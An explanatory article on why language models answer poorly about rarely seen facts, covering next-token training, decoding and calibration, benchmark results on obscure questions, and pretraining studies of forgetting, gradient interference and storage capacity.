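# Why language models are unreliable on rarely seen topics, and what reinforcement learning does about it

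## What is sparse knowledge, and how are language models trained?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to write text by training on a very large body of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A model can answer many questions from its weights alone (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts), without a search engine or a supplied document. Researchers call what it can answer this way its parametric knowledge.

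Some facts appear in the training text far more often than others. The capital of France appears in it an enormous number of times, while the birthplace of a minor nineteenth-century composer may appear only in one encyclopedia entry and a couple of concert programmes. Facts and topics that appear only a few times are called long-tail knowledge. Each is rare, but together they are numerous. A model's knowledge of them is sparse, meaning that it comes from very few sentences of training text.

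Suppose someone asks a model a hundred times where such a composer was born, starting a new conversation each time. Ten answers give the right town, forty give the same wrong town, and the other fifty are spread over many other wrong towns. The composer is invented and the numbers are illustrative, but explaining what could cause this pattern and what might fix it requires covering most of how language models work.

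### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often one token, while a rare name is often several. Given some text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate this in *Speech and Language Processing* with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text.

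A language model answers questions using the same loop. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the most likely next token may be "Charles", and after "Charles" the most likely token is "Darwin". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if a town's name takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the model produces that name about 40% of the time.

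Training needs no human labels at this point, because the text itself contains the right continuation. At each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and computes the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −log(probability of the true next token)

In the toy example, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 (with natural logarithms), if the next token is "all", and −log 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that". The loss would be zero if the model had given the true token a probability of 1. The program averages the loss over a batch of text, works out how to change each weight slightly to lower the average, makes those changes and moves on to the next batch. The same increase in probability reduces the loss more when the probability starts low. Raising "that" from 0.08 to 0.16 cuts its loss by 0.69, while raising "all" from 0.44 to 0.52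 cuts its loss by only 0.17.

This formula has no term for whether the text is true. If a programme note gives the wrong birthplace, training on it raises the probability of that town just as it would if the town were correct.

### Three stages of training

Developers call the first and largest stage pretraining. They run the procedure above on text from the web and more carefully chosen material. Jurafsky and Martin describe one web collection of 156 billion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but answers questions erratically. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and Italy, which is a reasonable way to continue the text but doesn't answer the question.

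Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the model to imitate the answers. As Lambert points out, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that it usually counts only the tokens of the answer. The datasets are small compared with those used in pretraining. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 recipe that ChatGPT built on, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. Most of what a model can say about obscure composers must therefore come from pretraining.

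In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model receives prompts without answers and writes its own. A grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call each sampled answer a rollout, and the training is on-policy when the rollouts come from the current version of the model rather than from a collection made beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) argues that the main theoretical difference from imitation is that a grader can also mark answers as wrong, while example answers give only positive feedback.

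In the composer example, imitating a sentence with the right town lowers the probability of the wrong towns only because probabilities must add up to one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its most likely wrong town in about four out of ten rollouts, and the grader penalizes that specific answer. But the grader can score only what the model writes, so a right answer that never appears in the rollouts earns no reward.

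The term "reinforcement learning" covers two arrangements that differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model usually gives each answer a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, a rater is equally likely to prefer either answer, and if one answer leads by 2, the chance that a rater prefers it is about 88%. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. This method suits requests such as explaining the economic idea of opportunity cost, where clarity and helpfulness matter and there is no single right text.

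The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. If the model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, it gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is often a set of tests that the code must pass.

A question about a birthplace can be checked against a reference answer, since there is only one right town. Checking is a little harder than in arithmetic, because the model may answer in a full sentence or spell the town differently. Goldberg suggested in 2023 that a second language model could compare the answer with the reference, so that a person isn't needed at every step. Human preference is a much worse guide here, because a rater who has never heard of the composer may well choose between two fluent answers naming different towns by picking the more confident one. Findings about one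 kind of reward may therefore not apply to the other.

Developers now repeat and interleave the three stages rather than running them once in order, and the last stage has grown. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that made verifiable rewards popular, took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. By 2026, several developers were training separate specialist models with much longer reinforcement learning runs, then merging their skills into one final model, which learns from the specialists on text it generates itself.

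### From probabilities to answers

A trained model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a decoding method chooses among them. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. For the question about the composer, it produces the same wrong town every time, so a test that records one greedy answer per question can't show that the model also gave the right town some probability. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the right town appears in about one answer out of ten. A fact's accessibility is the share of sampled answers that are correct.

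Most systems sample with a temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens. In Jurafsky and Martin's toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. A lower temperature doesn't help in the composer example. If each town is a single token and the scattered 50% is spread evenly over ten towns, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the right town's probability from 10% to about 5% and raises the most likely wrong town's from 40% to about 82%.

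Researchers who want to know whether a right answer is within reach at all use pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues introduced the measure for computer code in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the composer, p is 0.1, which gives 10% for one sample, 65% for ten and over 99% for fifty. In practice nobody knows p, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives values that are too low on average. The paper's remedy is to draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random choice of k from those n would include a correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@5 is 45%, whereas putting the estimate 0.1 into the formula gives 41%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026)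 stresses that all this assumes the samples are independent draws from the model.

A high pass@k can be misleading. Fifty samples will almost certainly include the composer's real birthplace, but a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which one is right, and the most frequent answer is the wrong town. Pass@k also doesn't distinguish knowledge from luck. A model with no information about this composer, choosing evenly among ten plausible towns that include the right one, would have the same pass@k for every k.

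*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) defines calibration as a match between the probabilities a model assigns and the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% should be right. Calibration describes many answers taken together, so a well-calibrated model can assign 40% to a wrong birthplace if about four in ten of the answers it assigns 40% are right.

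Cross-entropy loss favors calibrated models. On questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives a probability of 0.4 to an answer that is right 60% of the time has an average loss of about 0.75. Raising the probability to 0.6 lowers the loss to 0.67, the minimum for these questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) treats calibration as a natural consequence of training with this loss, and notes that reinforcement learning may move a model away from it. A model's wording also doesn't always reflect its probabilities, since "He was born in" followed by a town reads the same whether the model gave the town a probability of 40% or 99%.

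### Brittle knowledge and its possible causes

Knowledge is brittle when a model's accuracy depends on how a question is worded, when its answers change from one sample to the next, or when it gives a wrong answer with full confidence. The composer's birthplace shows the second and third faults. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first, in which a model can answer where the band Oasis played its first gig, the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which famous band first played there.

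Under their definitions, a model encodes a fact if it can complete the fact at least once in a context like the one in which it was learned, such as the opening of the encyclopedia article that contains it. It knows the fact only if it correctly answers every question in a set that varies the wording and asks about the fact in both directions. Recall is the step in between, producing an encoded fact in a new context.

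There are three possible explanations for the model's wrong answers about the composer's birthplace. One is that the model may never have learned it, because no training document gave it or because the few mentions left no usable trace. In that case, the ten right answers in a hundred are guesses, perhaps helped by the fact that many musicians came from that town. Calderon and colleagues recommend changing pretraining in such cases, for instance by using wider training data or a larger model. A developer can also have the system look the answer up. Failing that, the best response is abstention, which means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer.

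The model may instead have learned the birthplace but have trouble recalling it. It would supply the right town if given the first lines of the composer's encyclopedia entry, but it usually fails when asked the question alone. Training on more text about the composer would then be an indirect fix. Calderon and colleagues suggest post-training, the stages after pretraining, which can improve how a model uses what it already encodes. They also suggest letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. Reinforcement learning looks promising here because some rollouts contain the right town, so a grader can reward them.

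Lastly, the model may have learned something false. One website may have copied an error from another, or the wrong town the model gives most often may be the birthplace of a different musician with the same surname. The model would then probably give the wrong town even in the encyclopedia's own context, and making recall easier would only make it repeat the error more consistently. The error can be fixed by correcting the training text or training directly against the wrong answer. Training against it requires a grader with a correct reference answer, because reinforcement learning will reward the mistake if the reference comes from the website with the error.

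The percentages alone don't show which diagnosis is right, and both can be. A faint memory of the right town combined with a strong association with a namesake's town would produce 10% and 40%, and a developer would then have two faults to fix.

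## How much worse are models on rarely seen topics?

The invented composer is a single case, but researchers have measured the same weakness across thousands of real questions. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues worked out a way to count the documents in a model's training text that were relevant to each trivia question. BLOOM, an openly published model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters (adjustable weights), answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were ten thousand.

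### Counting documents

A simple text search misses most statements of a fact because writers can word it in many ways. Kandpal and colleagues instead counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They used an entity linker, a program that finds names in text and matches them to database entries, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Running it over 2.1 terabytes of training text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions.

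A document that mentions Dante and Florence doesn't necessarily say that he was born there. The researchers read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27% contained something relevant. If the same rates hold for rare facts, only about three of every ten counted documents give the answer. The linker also misses relevant documents. When it found none for a question, the researchers assumed an error and dropped the question, so their results don't cover facts that never appear in the training text.

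Counting the documents that mention a question's subject and answer together mattered most for rare facts. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mention only the subject, or only the answer. But among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither of these simpler counts correlated with accuracy. A million mentions of the composer's home town in the training text would hardly help if only three documents connected him with it.

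A correlation like this could have another cause, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text. Then they chose 100 questions from each range of document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of C4. They trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the difference between them was small.

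The experiment is good evidence that models get well-covered facts right because they trained on documents about them. It is weaker evidence about rare facts, because the first model knew so little about them that deleting their documents could hardly lower its score. It also didn't test whether adding twenty documents about an obscure composer would fix the model's answers, which is what a developer would care about.

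Models don't seem to do worse on obscure topics because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with questions that five people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, scoring each person against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which is the opposite of the pattern in models. When the researchers gave the models a paragraph containing the answer, the models' accuracy followed the human pattern. The researchers suggest this pattern arises because questions about rare subjects tend to be simpler and the articles shorter.

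This rules out the idea that rare questions are harder to understand, but rare facts could still be harder to memorize for reasons other than their frequency. For example, an obscure composer may have an unusual name or share a surname with someone better known, which might make facts about them harder to memorize but wouldn't cause much trouble for a reader with the article open.

### Using popularity in place of counts

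Many developers don't publish their training text, and even when they do, counting how often a subject appears in it takes a lot of computation. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead used the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. Its dataset, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions, made by drawing facts at random from Wikidata, a public database, and putting them into question templates. The facts cover 16 kinds of relationship, such as a person's occupation or a film's director.

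The best of the ten models tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 35% of all the questions correctly. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, it scored 19%, and models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%.

Even these low scores probably include many correct guesses. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, and if it answers "red" when asked for the color of something, it will sometimes be right. Accuracy on questions about countries was high and unrelated to page views, while accuracy on questions about film directors, which are much harder to guess, rose steadily with page views. Averaging over all 16 relationships therefore makes the drop in knowledge look smaller than it is.

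Page views are also a rough substitute for exposure, particularly for rarely seen subjects. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could compare the two directly because they used OLMo, a family of models whose training text is all public. They counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products in 7.4 trillion tokens of text. The rank correlation between mentions and page views, which would be 1 if both gave the same order, was 0.76 on average. It was 0.10 for the least-mentioned entities and practically zero for the least-mentioned people.

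The contrast comes partly from how the researchers chose the entities. From 5,000 of each type, they took the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest. Leaving out the middle raises the overall correlation, and looking only within one narrow group lowers it. The correlation was also fairly low among the most-mentioned entities, at 0.41. Still, page views seem useful for telling famous people from obscure ones but almost useless for telling which of two obscure people appears more often in the training text. PopQA can therefore show that accuracy is low in the long tail, but not how accuracy changes between, say, entities that appear in three documents and entities that appear in thirty.

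Mozafari and colleagues tested which entities the models rate as popular, not whether the models answer questions about them correctly. They also counted mentions of single names, and Kandpal and colleagues found that this kind of count stopped predicting accuracy for the rarest facts.

### Old forecasts and current scores

The two early studies disagreed about whether larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues found that on questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that a model would need more than one quintillion (10^18) parameters to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives a figure of one quadrillion, a thousand times smaller, and the estimate varied with the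 models and questions used. Mallen and colleagues were more pessimistic. They found that larger models improved mainly on popular subjects, and they didn't expect models of any practical size to learn much about the long tail of rarer ones.

The results may disagree because the questions differ. Mallen and colleagues point out that popular subjects dominate Natural Questions, so even its rare questions may be less obscure than PopQA's rarest. A model could improve steadily on the rare questions in Natural Questions while barely improving on the rarest in PopQA.

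Newer models have done far better than either forecast suggested. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 1,000 questions selected and corrected from an earlier OpenAI test. One question asks for the exact birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another asks how many games Matija Radović played for the Hofstra Pride in the 2017–18 season. Without search, GPT-4o answered 34% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the comparison, answered 55%. Google DeepMind (December 2025) reported 72% for Gemini 3 Pro. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools such as search get nearly everything right, so the errors models make without them are mostly failures of parametric knowledge.

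Their results also suggest that scale helps with obscure facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 28% of the questions correctly, about half as many as Pro. Both models attempted more than 96% of the questions, so unanswered questions don't explain the gap. Pro is presumably the larger network, though the two may differ in other ways.

Scores have risen even faster on AA-Omniscience, which covers specialist knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A typical question asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. When Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39% of its 6,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs the test, reported 57% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 67%.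 More recent training data can explain little of this rise, since fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025.

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a best accuracy of 68% on the new version, again for Claude Fable 5.1. Because the questions changed, this shouldn't be read as a one-point gain over the earlier 67%.

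None of these models can have close to a quintillion parameters, which would take up two million terabytes at two bytes each. The forecast went wrong, or at least stopped being useful, because it extended a trend among models trained in one way. BLOOM's sizes ranged from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, a factor of about 300, and the forecast extended the line by another factor of more than five million. It also assumed that nothing else would change. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues described the largest models as trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, and they expected only small gains from five times as much data. The OLMo models' training text is already more than ten times that size.

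It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from more data, better data, larger models or later stages of training, because the leading developers don't publish enough detail. The newer tests also use different questions, so they don't show what today's models would score on facts with ten relevant documents. The prediction that models of practical size would remain unable to learn long-tail knowledge looks wrong, but the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience still fails to answer about a third of the questions correctly.

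### Hard questions are not always rare ones

The new tests measure something slightly different from the old ones, because their developers selected questions that models got wrong instead of selecting them by document counts. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test without search whose questions reflect the interests of many users and whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, but its developers kept only the questions that models found difficult. Some of those facts may be quite common in training text. A low score therefore shows that models are unreliable on some facts, and rarity is only one possible reason.

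Choosing questions this way can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time. If it happens to fail when the developers try it, the question goes into the test. When this happens with many questions, the model scores lower on the finished test than it would on fresh questions of the same kind. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select questions. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on their test than on the original SimpleQA, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher. Part of the gap between GPT-4o and its successors is therefore probably an artifact of the selection. The rise from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro isn't affected, since neither model was used to select questions.

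Accuracy also depends on how often a model guesses when it is unsure. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy counts each refusal as a miss, so it understates what a model that often declines could answer. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, which cut refusals to under 1% on average and made the scores easier to compare as measures of knowledge. Scores from before and after that change should not be combined in one trend line.

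The official answer to a question about an obscure fact may be wrong. The original SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, and sources often disagree on these dates. When Haas and colleagues checked 1,218 questions against several sources, they removed 145 (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also began accepting a reasonable range for many numerical answers. These corrections raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. The final selection of difficult questions then lowered it to 55.6.

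So a few points of the apparent weakness came from the test. That is far too little to explain the drop from 55% to 25% that Kandpal and colleagues measured, but it is a good reason not to conclude much from small differences between models. Calderon and colleagues avoid some of this problem in their question set, WikiProfile, by requiring each question to have exactly one correct answer that doesn't change over time.

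Conflicting sources may also affect the models directly. A test developer can drop a question when two websites give different founding dates, but a model trained on both websites learns from both. For a famous city, hundreds of other documents would make the correct date clear, but a small municipality may have no others.

### Rare languages, dialects and specialist tasks

There is less evidence beyond single facts. Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their result applies to other tasks, though they cite Razeghi and colleagues (2022), who found that performance on mathematical reasoning also correlated with frequency in the training data. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys research on languages, dialects, cultures and professions that appear rarely in training text. Much of that research concerns older models, so it is better evidence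 that these weaknesses exist than of how large they are now.

The most informative studies keep the task the same and change only how common its form is. One benchmark, ReDial, presents reasoning problems in both standardized English and African American Vernacular English. Badhe and colleagues report that models often fail in the dialect on problems they reliably solve in standardized English. The models evidently have the reasoning skill but fail to apply it to less familiar wording. Many people write Indian languages in the Latin alphabet when they text. Models also perform worse on these messages than on the same languages in their native scripts, even when they seem to have understood what the writer wants.

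In both cases, more training on the problems themselves may be the wrong remedy. A model that can solve a problem in one form needs to learn to recognize it in another. This is more like the Oasis example, where a model can answer a question in one direction but not the other, than like a fact the model never learned.

Comparisons between whole languages are harder to interpret. Badhe and colleagues describe severe drops in performance for African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, which have far less text on the web than English. But these languages also have complex word forms, and tokenizers designed mainly for English tend to split their words into many small pieces. Scarce text may therefore not be the only cause of the drops, and adding more Amharic text while keeping the same tokenizer might help less than a developer expects.

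A model's accuracy depends on the place a question is about as well as the language it is asked in. In the CPopQA benchmark, models ranked holidays in the United States accurately by popularity but did substantially worse with cultural events in regions with less presence online, including Sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. This fits the pattern for individual facts, since customs that are popular in those regions may still be rare in the training text.

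Models are also uneven in specialist work. According to Badhe and colleagues, they can do well on standardized bar exam questions and still invent details about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts. A lawyer who tested a model on well-known law could easily overestimate how well it would handle a filing in a small county court.

The MIMIC-RD study found that openly available models missed about 60% of the rare diseases in its cases, even when the prompt included the relevant signs and symptoms. Rare diseases are often hard for doctors to diagnose too, and some look like common ones, so the 60% reflects the difficulty of the diagnosis as well as the models' lack of exposure to these diseases. Separating the two would require comparing models with people, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia questions.

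## Why does next-token prediction learn rare material weakly?

The training text often contains a sentence stating an obscure fact, but the model learns little from it during pretraining. Researchers have traced this to several causes, which can all affect the same fact. The fact contributes very little to the loss, and training on other text can overwrite it. It competes with other material for the network's capacity, and the few documents that state it may all use the same words. How well the model learns the fact also depends on when in training those documents appear.

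### A tiny share of the loss

Pretraining lowers the average loss over all tokens. Suppose ten documents give the composer's birthplace, and a model that knows nothing about him gives the right town a probability of 1 in 200 each time. Each mention adds −log(1/200), or about 5.3, to the total loss, so learning the town perfectly would remove about 53. OLMo's training text has 7.4 trillion tokens, so the average loss would fall by about seven trillionths.

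By comparison, suppose commas make up 4% of the tokens and the model gets slightly better at predicting them, cutting the loss on each by 0.001. The total loss then falls by about 300 million, which is more than it would fall if the model learned five million composers' birthplaces.

Badhe and colleagues point out that the expected change a fact makes to the weights is proportional to how often the fact appears. They add that a generic guess often lowers the loss more than the specific truth does. In their example, a model predicts that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. That guess improves predictions across many sentences, while knowing one person's actual occupation helps with only a few.

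A small share of the loss can't be the whole explanation. Knowing the town still lowers the loss slightly, so a network with unlimited capacity and training should eventually learn it. Each mention of a surprising town name also changes the weights more than a word the model already predicts well.

Next-token prediction learns rare material weakly because the mentions are so far apart. With batches of about four million tokens, training on 7.4 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 million steps, and the composer appears in ten of them. If the mentions are evenly spaced, the model trains on other text for nearly 180,000 steps between mentions.

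### Forgetting between exposures

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured what happens in such gaps. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that no model could have read about them. Then they took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and continued training them with the passages inserted into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased. Throughout, they tracked the probability that the models assigned to key phrases from the passages.

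Each exposure raised the probability, which then fell as training continued on other text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure erased roughly 15 to 25% of the gain in log probability. Word-for-word repeats produced larger gains than paraphrases, but the gains from repeats faded faster, and the two ended at a similar level.

If that trend continues, the gain disappears after between 70 billion and a little over a trillion tokens, depending on the type of test and how far the model had trained. Chang and colleagues therefore proposed a learnability threshold. If mentions of a fact are further apart than this threshold, the model forgets each one before the next appears and never learns the fact, however long it trains. The composer's mentions are about 740 billion tokens apart, which is more than most of these estimates.

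The threshold is still a hypothesis. The researchers followed the forgetting for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, so they had to extend the line more than tenfold to reach zero. Any straight line that slopes down eventually reaches zero, but if forgetting actually slows down, a trace of each mention could survive and there would be no threshold. The researchers also measured probabilities and didn't test whether the model would answer correctly when asked.

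The comparison of models is more solid. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. More training teaches a model more facts but doesn't seem to make it learn them faster. The gains also seem to last longer in the larger model. For paraphrased passages at the middle stage of training, they were projected to disappear completely after about 230 billion tokens in the larger model and 13 billion in the smaller one, though different learning rates (the size of each weight change) may account for part of that gap.

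### Gradient interference

*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient interference to explain the advantage of larger models. Interference occurs when the weight changes that help with one batch of text (its gradient) undo what the network learned from another.

Their argument starts from a formula that fits the loss of many language models:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

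Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data the last term vanishes, but A/N^α remains. A small model's loss therefore can't fall below L₀ + A/N^α, while a large enough model can get below that level with finite data. So the large model must predict some part of the text better than the small one ever will. The formula may not hold for unlimited data, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, and it doesn't show which part of the text the large model predicts better.

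To find out, they trained small networks on a mixture of 32 artificial tasks. Each task depends on a set of features of the input, and some features matter more than others. The tasks share no features, and the network has room for only a limited number of them. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × importance of the feature within the task

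Suppose there are only two tasks, which make up 97% and 3% of the examples, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.97, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.03, so a network with room for five features will learn nothing about the rare task, although it could learn that task easily if it trained on nothing else.

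Training produces this result through interference. A common task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong. A wide network soon learns the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients shrink and barely change the spare features. In a narrow network, some error on the common tasks always remains, so batch after batch pulls the features back towards those tasks.

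In an experiment, Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for many steps and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned the task after each of these batches and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it.

They then pretrained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens, adding short sequences from a made-up task to ordinary text. In one task, the model sees two arbitrary tokens and must predict a label that depends on their places in a hidden order of 100 tokens. When the task was rare, only the larger models learned it. These models also did well on pairs of tokens held back from training, so they had learned the order and not just memorized the pairs. Bunching the examples, such as supplying 100 every 100 batches instead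 of one per batch, made the models worse at the task.

The direct evidence of interference is less clear. Huang and colleagues looked at the neurons most involved in the task and compared the weight changes from ordinary text with the changes that would help the task, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter one. Taken literally, 0.10 means that ordinary text slightly helped the task. They instead point to the large swings from batch to batch in the small model, which they attribute to random collisions.

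The "rare" examples in this experiment were also far more common than a fact with ten mentions. Even the rarest setting had about one example every ten batches, or roughly 5,000 over the whole run. Every example was also evidence about the same hidden order, whereas a model can't learn one composer's birthplace from a sentence about another's. The experiment is therefore good evidence about rare skills but only suggestive about rare facts, though it fits with the faster forgetting in Chang and colleagues' smaller model.

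### Storage capacity per parameter

Interference depends on the network's capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this capacity in bits. Nobody knows how many bits of knowledge a web page contains, so they wrote biographies of invented people, giving each person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Specifying one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. A whole biography takes about 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

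They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on only these biographies. When each person appeared 1,000 times, in varied wording, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whether they were deep or wide. With 100 appearances, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter. A model with 100 million parameters can hold about 4.2 million biographies at 2 bits per parameter, but only half as many at 1 bit, because the training was too short for it to reach its full capacity.

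By this measure, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. Limited capacity therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to learning facts that a large model reads a thousand times. The measurements for biographies alone don't go below 100 exposures, so they can't show how many bits a model stores about a person whose biography it reads ten times.

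The results changed when seven-eighths of the training tokens came from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared so rarely that the model learned almost nothing about them. The model still saw the original people 100 times each, but it stored only about one-twentieth as much about them. When it saw them 1,000 times each, it stored nearly as much as a model that had seen them 100 times without the extra text, with a gap of only 1.3 times. The extra biographies therefore mostly slowed learning and took up little of the model's capacity.

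When the added text instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. This suggests that learning was slowed by the many facts too rare to learn, not simply by the larger amount of other text. The web contains an enormous number of such facts, so sentences about obscure composers, discontinued products and small-town councillors may make one another harder to learn.

Adding a marker to the start of every useful biography reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The marker identified useful text much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia article, and the model evidently learned to treat marked text differently. Such a marker might help with an obscure composer who has a Wikipedia article, but not with one who appears only in scattered concert programmes.

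Synthetic biographies let researchers count exposures exactly and rule out correct guesses based on earlier training data, but they remove many of the connections that help a model learn real facts. A real composer's surname and teachers can be clues to his country and city, and a model can use such connections to store or reconstruct his birthplace. The invented people's details are random and nearly independent of one another, so the model must memorize each one separately. The exact numbers of bits and exposures probably don't carry over to web text, even if the general pattern does.

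### Thresholds in mixed data

Real pretraining data mixes text that is dense in facts with much more ordinary web text. For example, less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's pretraining tokens come from Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of this mixing by adding synthetic biographies to real web text.

A 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, memorized almost none of the biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the tokens. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. The change was even sharper for a 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many people. Its accuracy rose from near zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

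Longer training barely helped. When the researchers kept the biographies at 20% and trained the smaller model 16 times longer, it read about each person around 3,000 times but still recalled almost nothing.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing the network to someone packing a knapsack. The network has limited capacity, and the best use of it is to store whatever lowers the average loss most per unit of capacity. Suppose one more unit lowers the loss by 5 points if used for web text and by 4 if used for biographies. All the capacity then goes to web text. If biographies become 50% more common, their value rises from 4 to 6, and storing them suddenly becomes the better use of capacity. A larger model reaches this point at a lower share of biographies, because it has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text and gains less from learning more.

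This account assumes that training uses the space as well as possible, which real training may not do. Still, it implies that the share of biographies at the threshold should fall with model size along a power law (a straight line when both axes are logarithmic), and the researchers found this with synthetic biographies and with real facts from Wikipedia. When they randomly deleted some of the biographies so that the remaining ones appeared more often, the model memorized more people in total.

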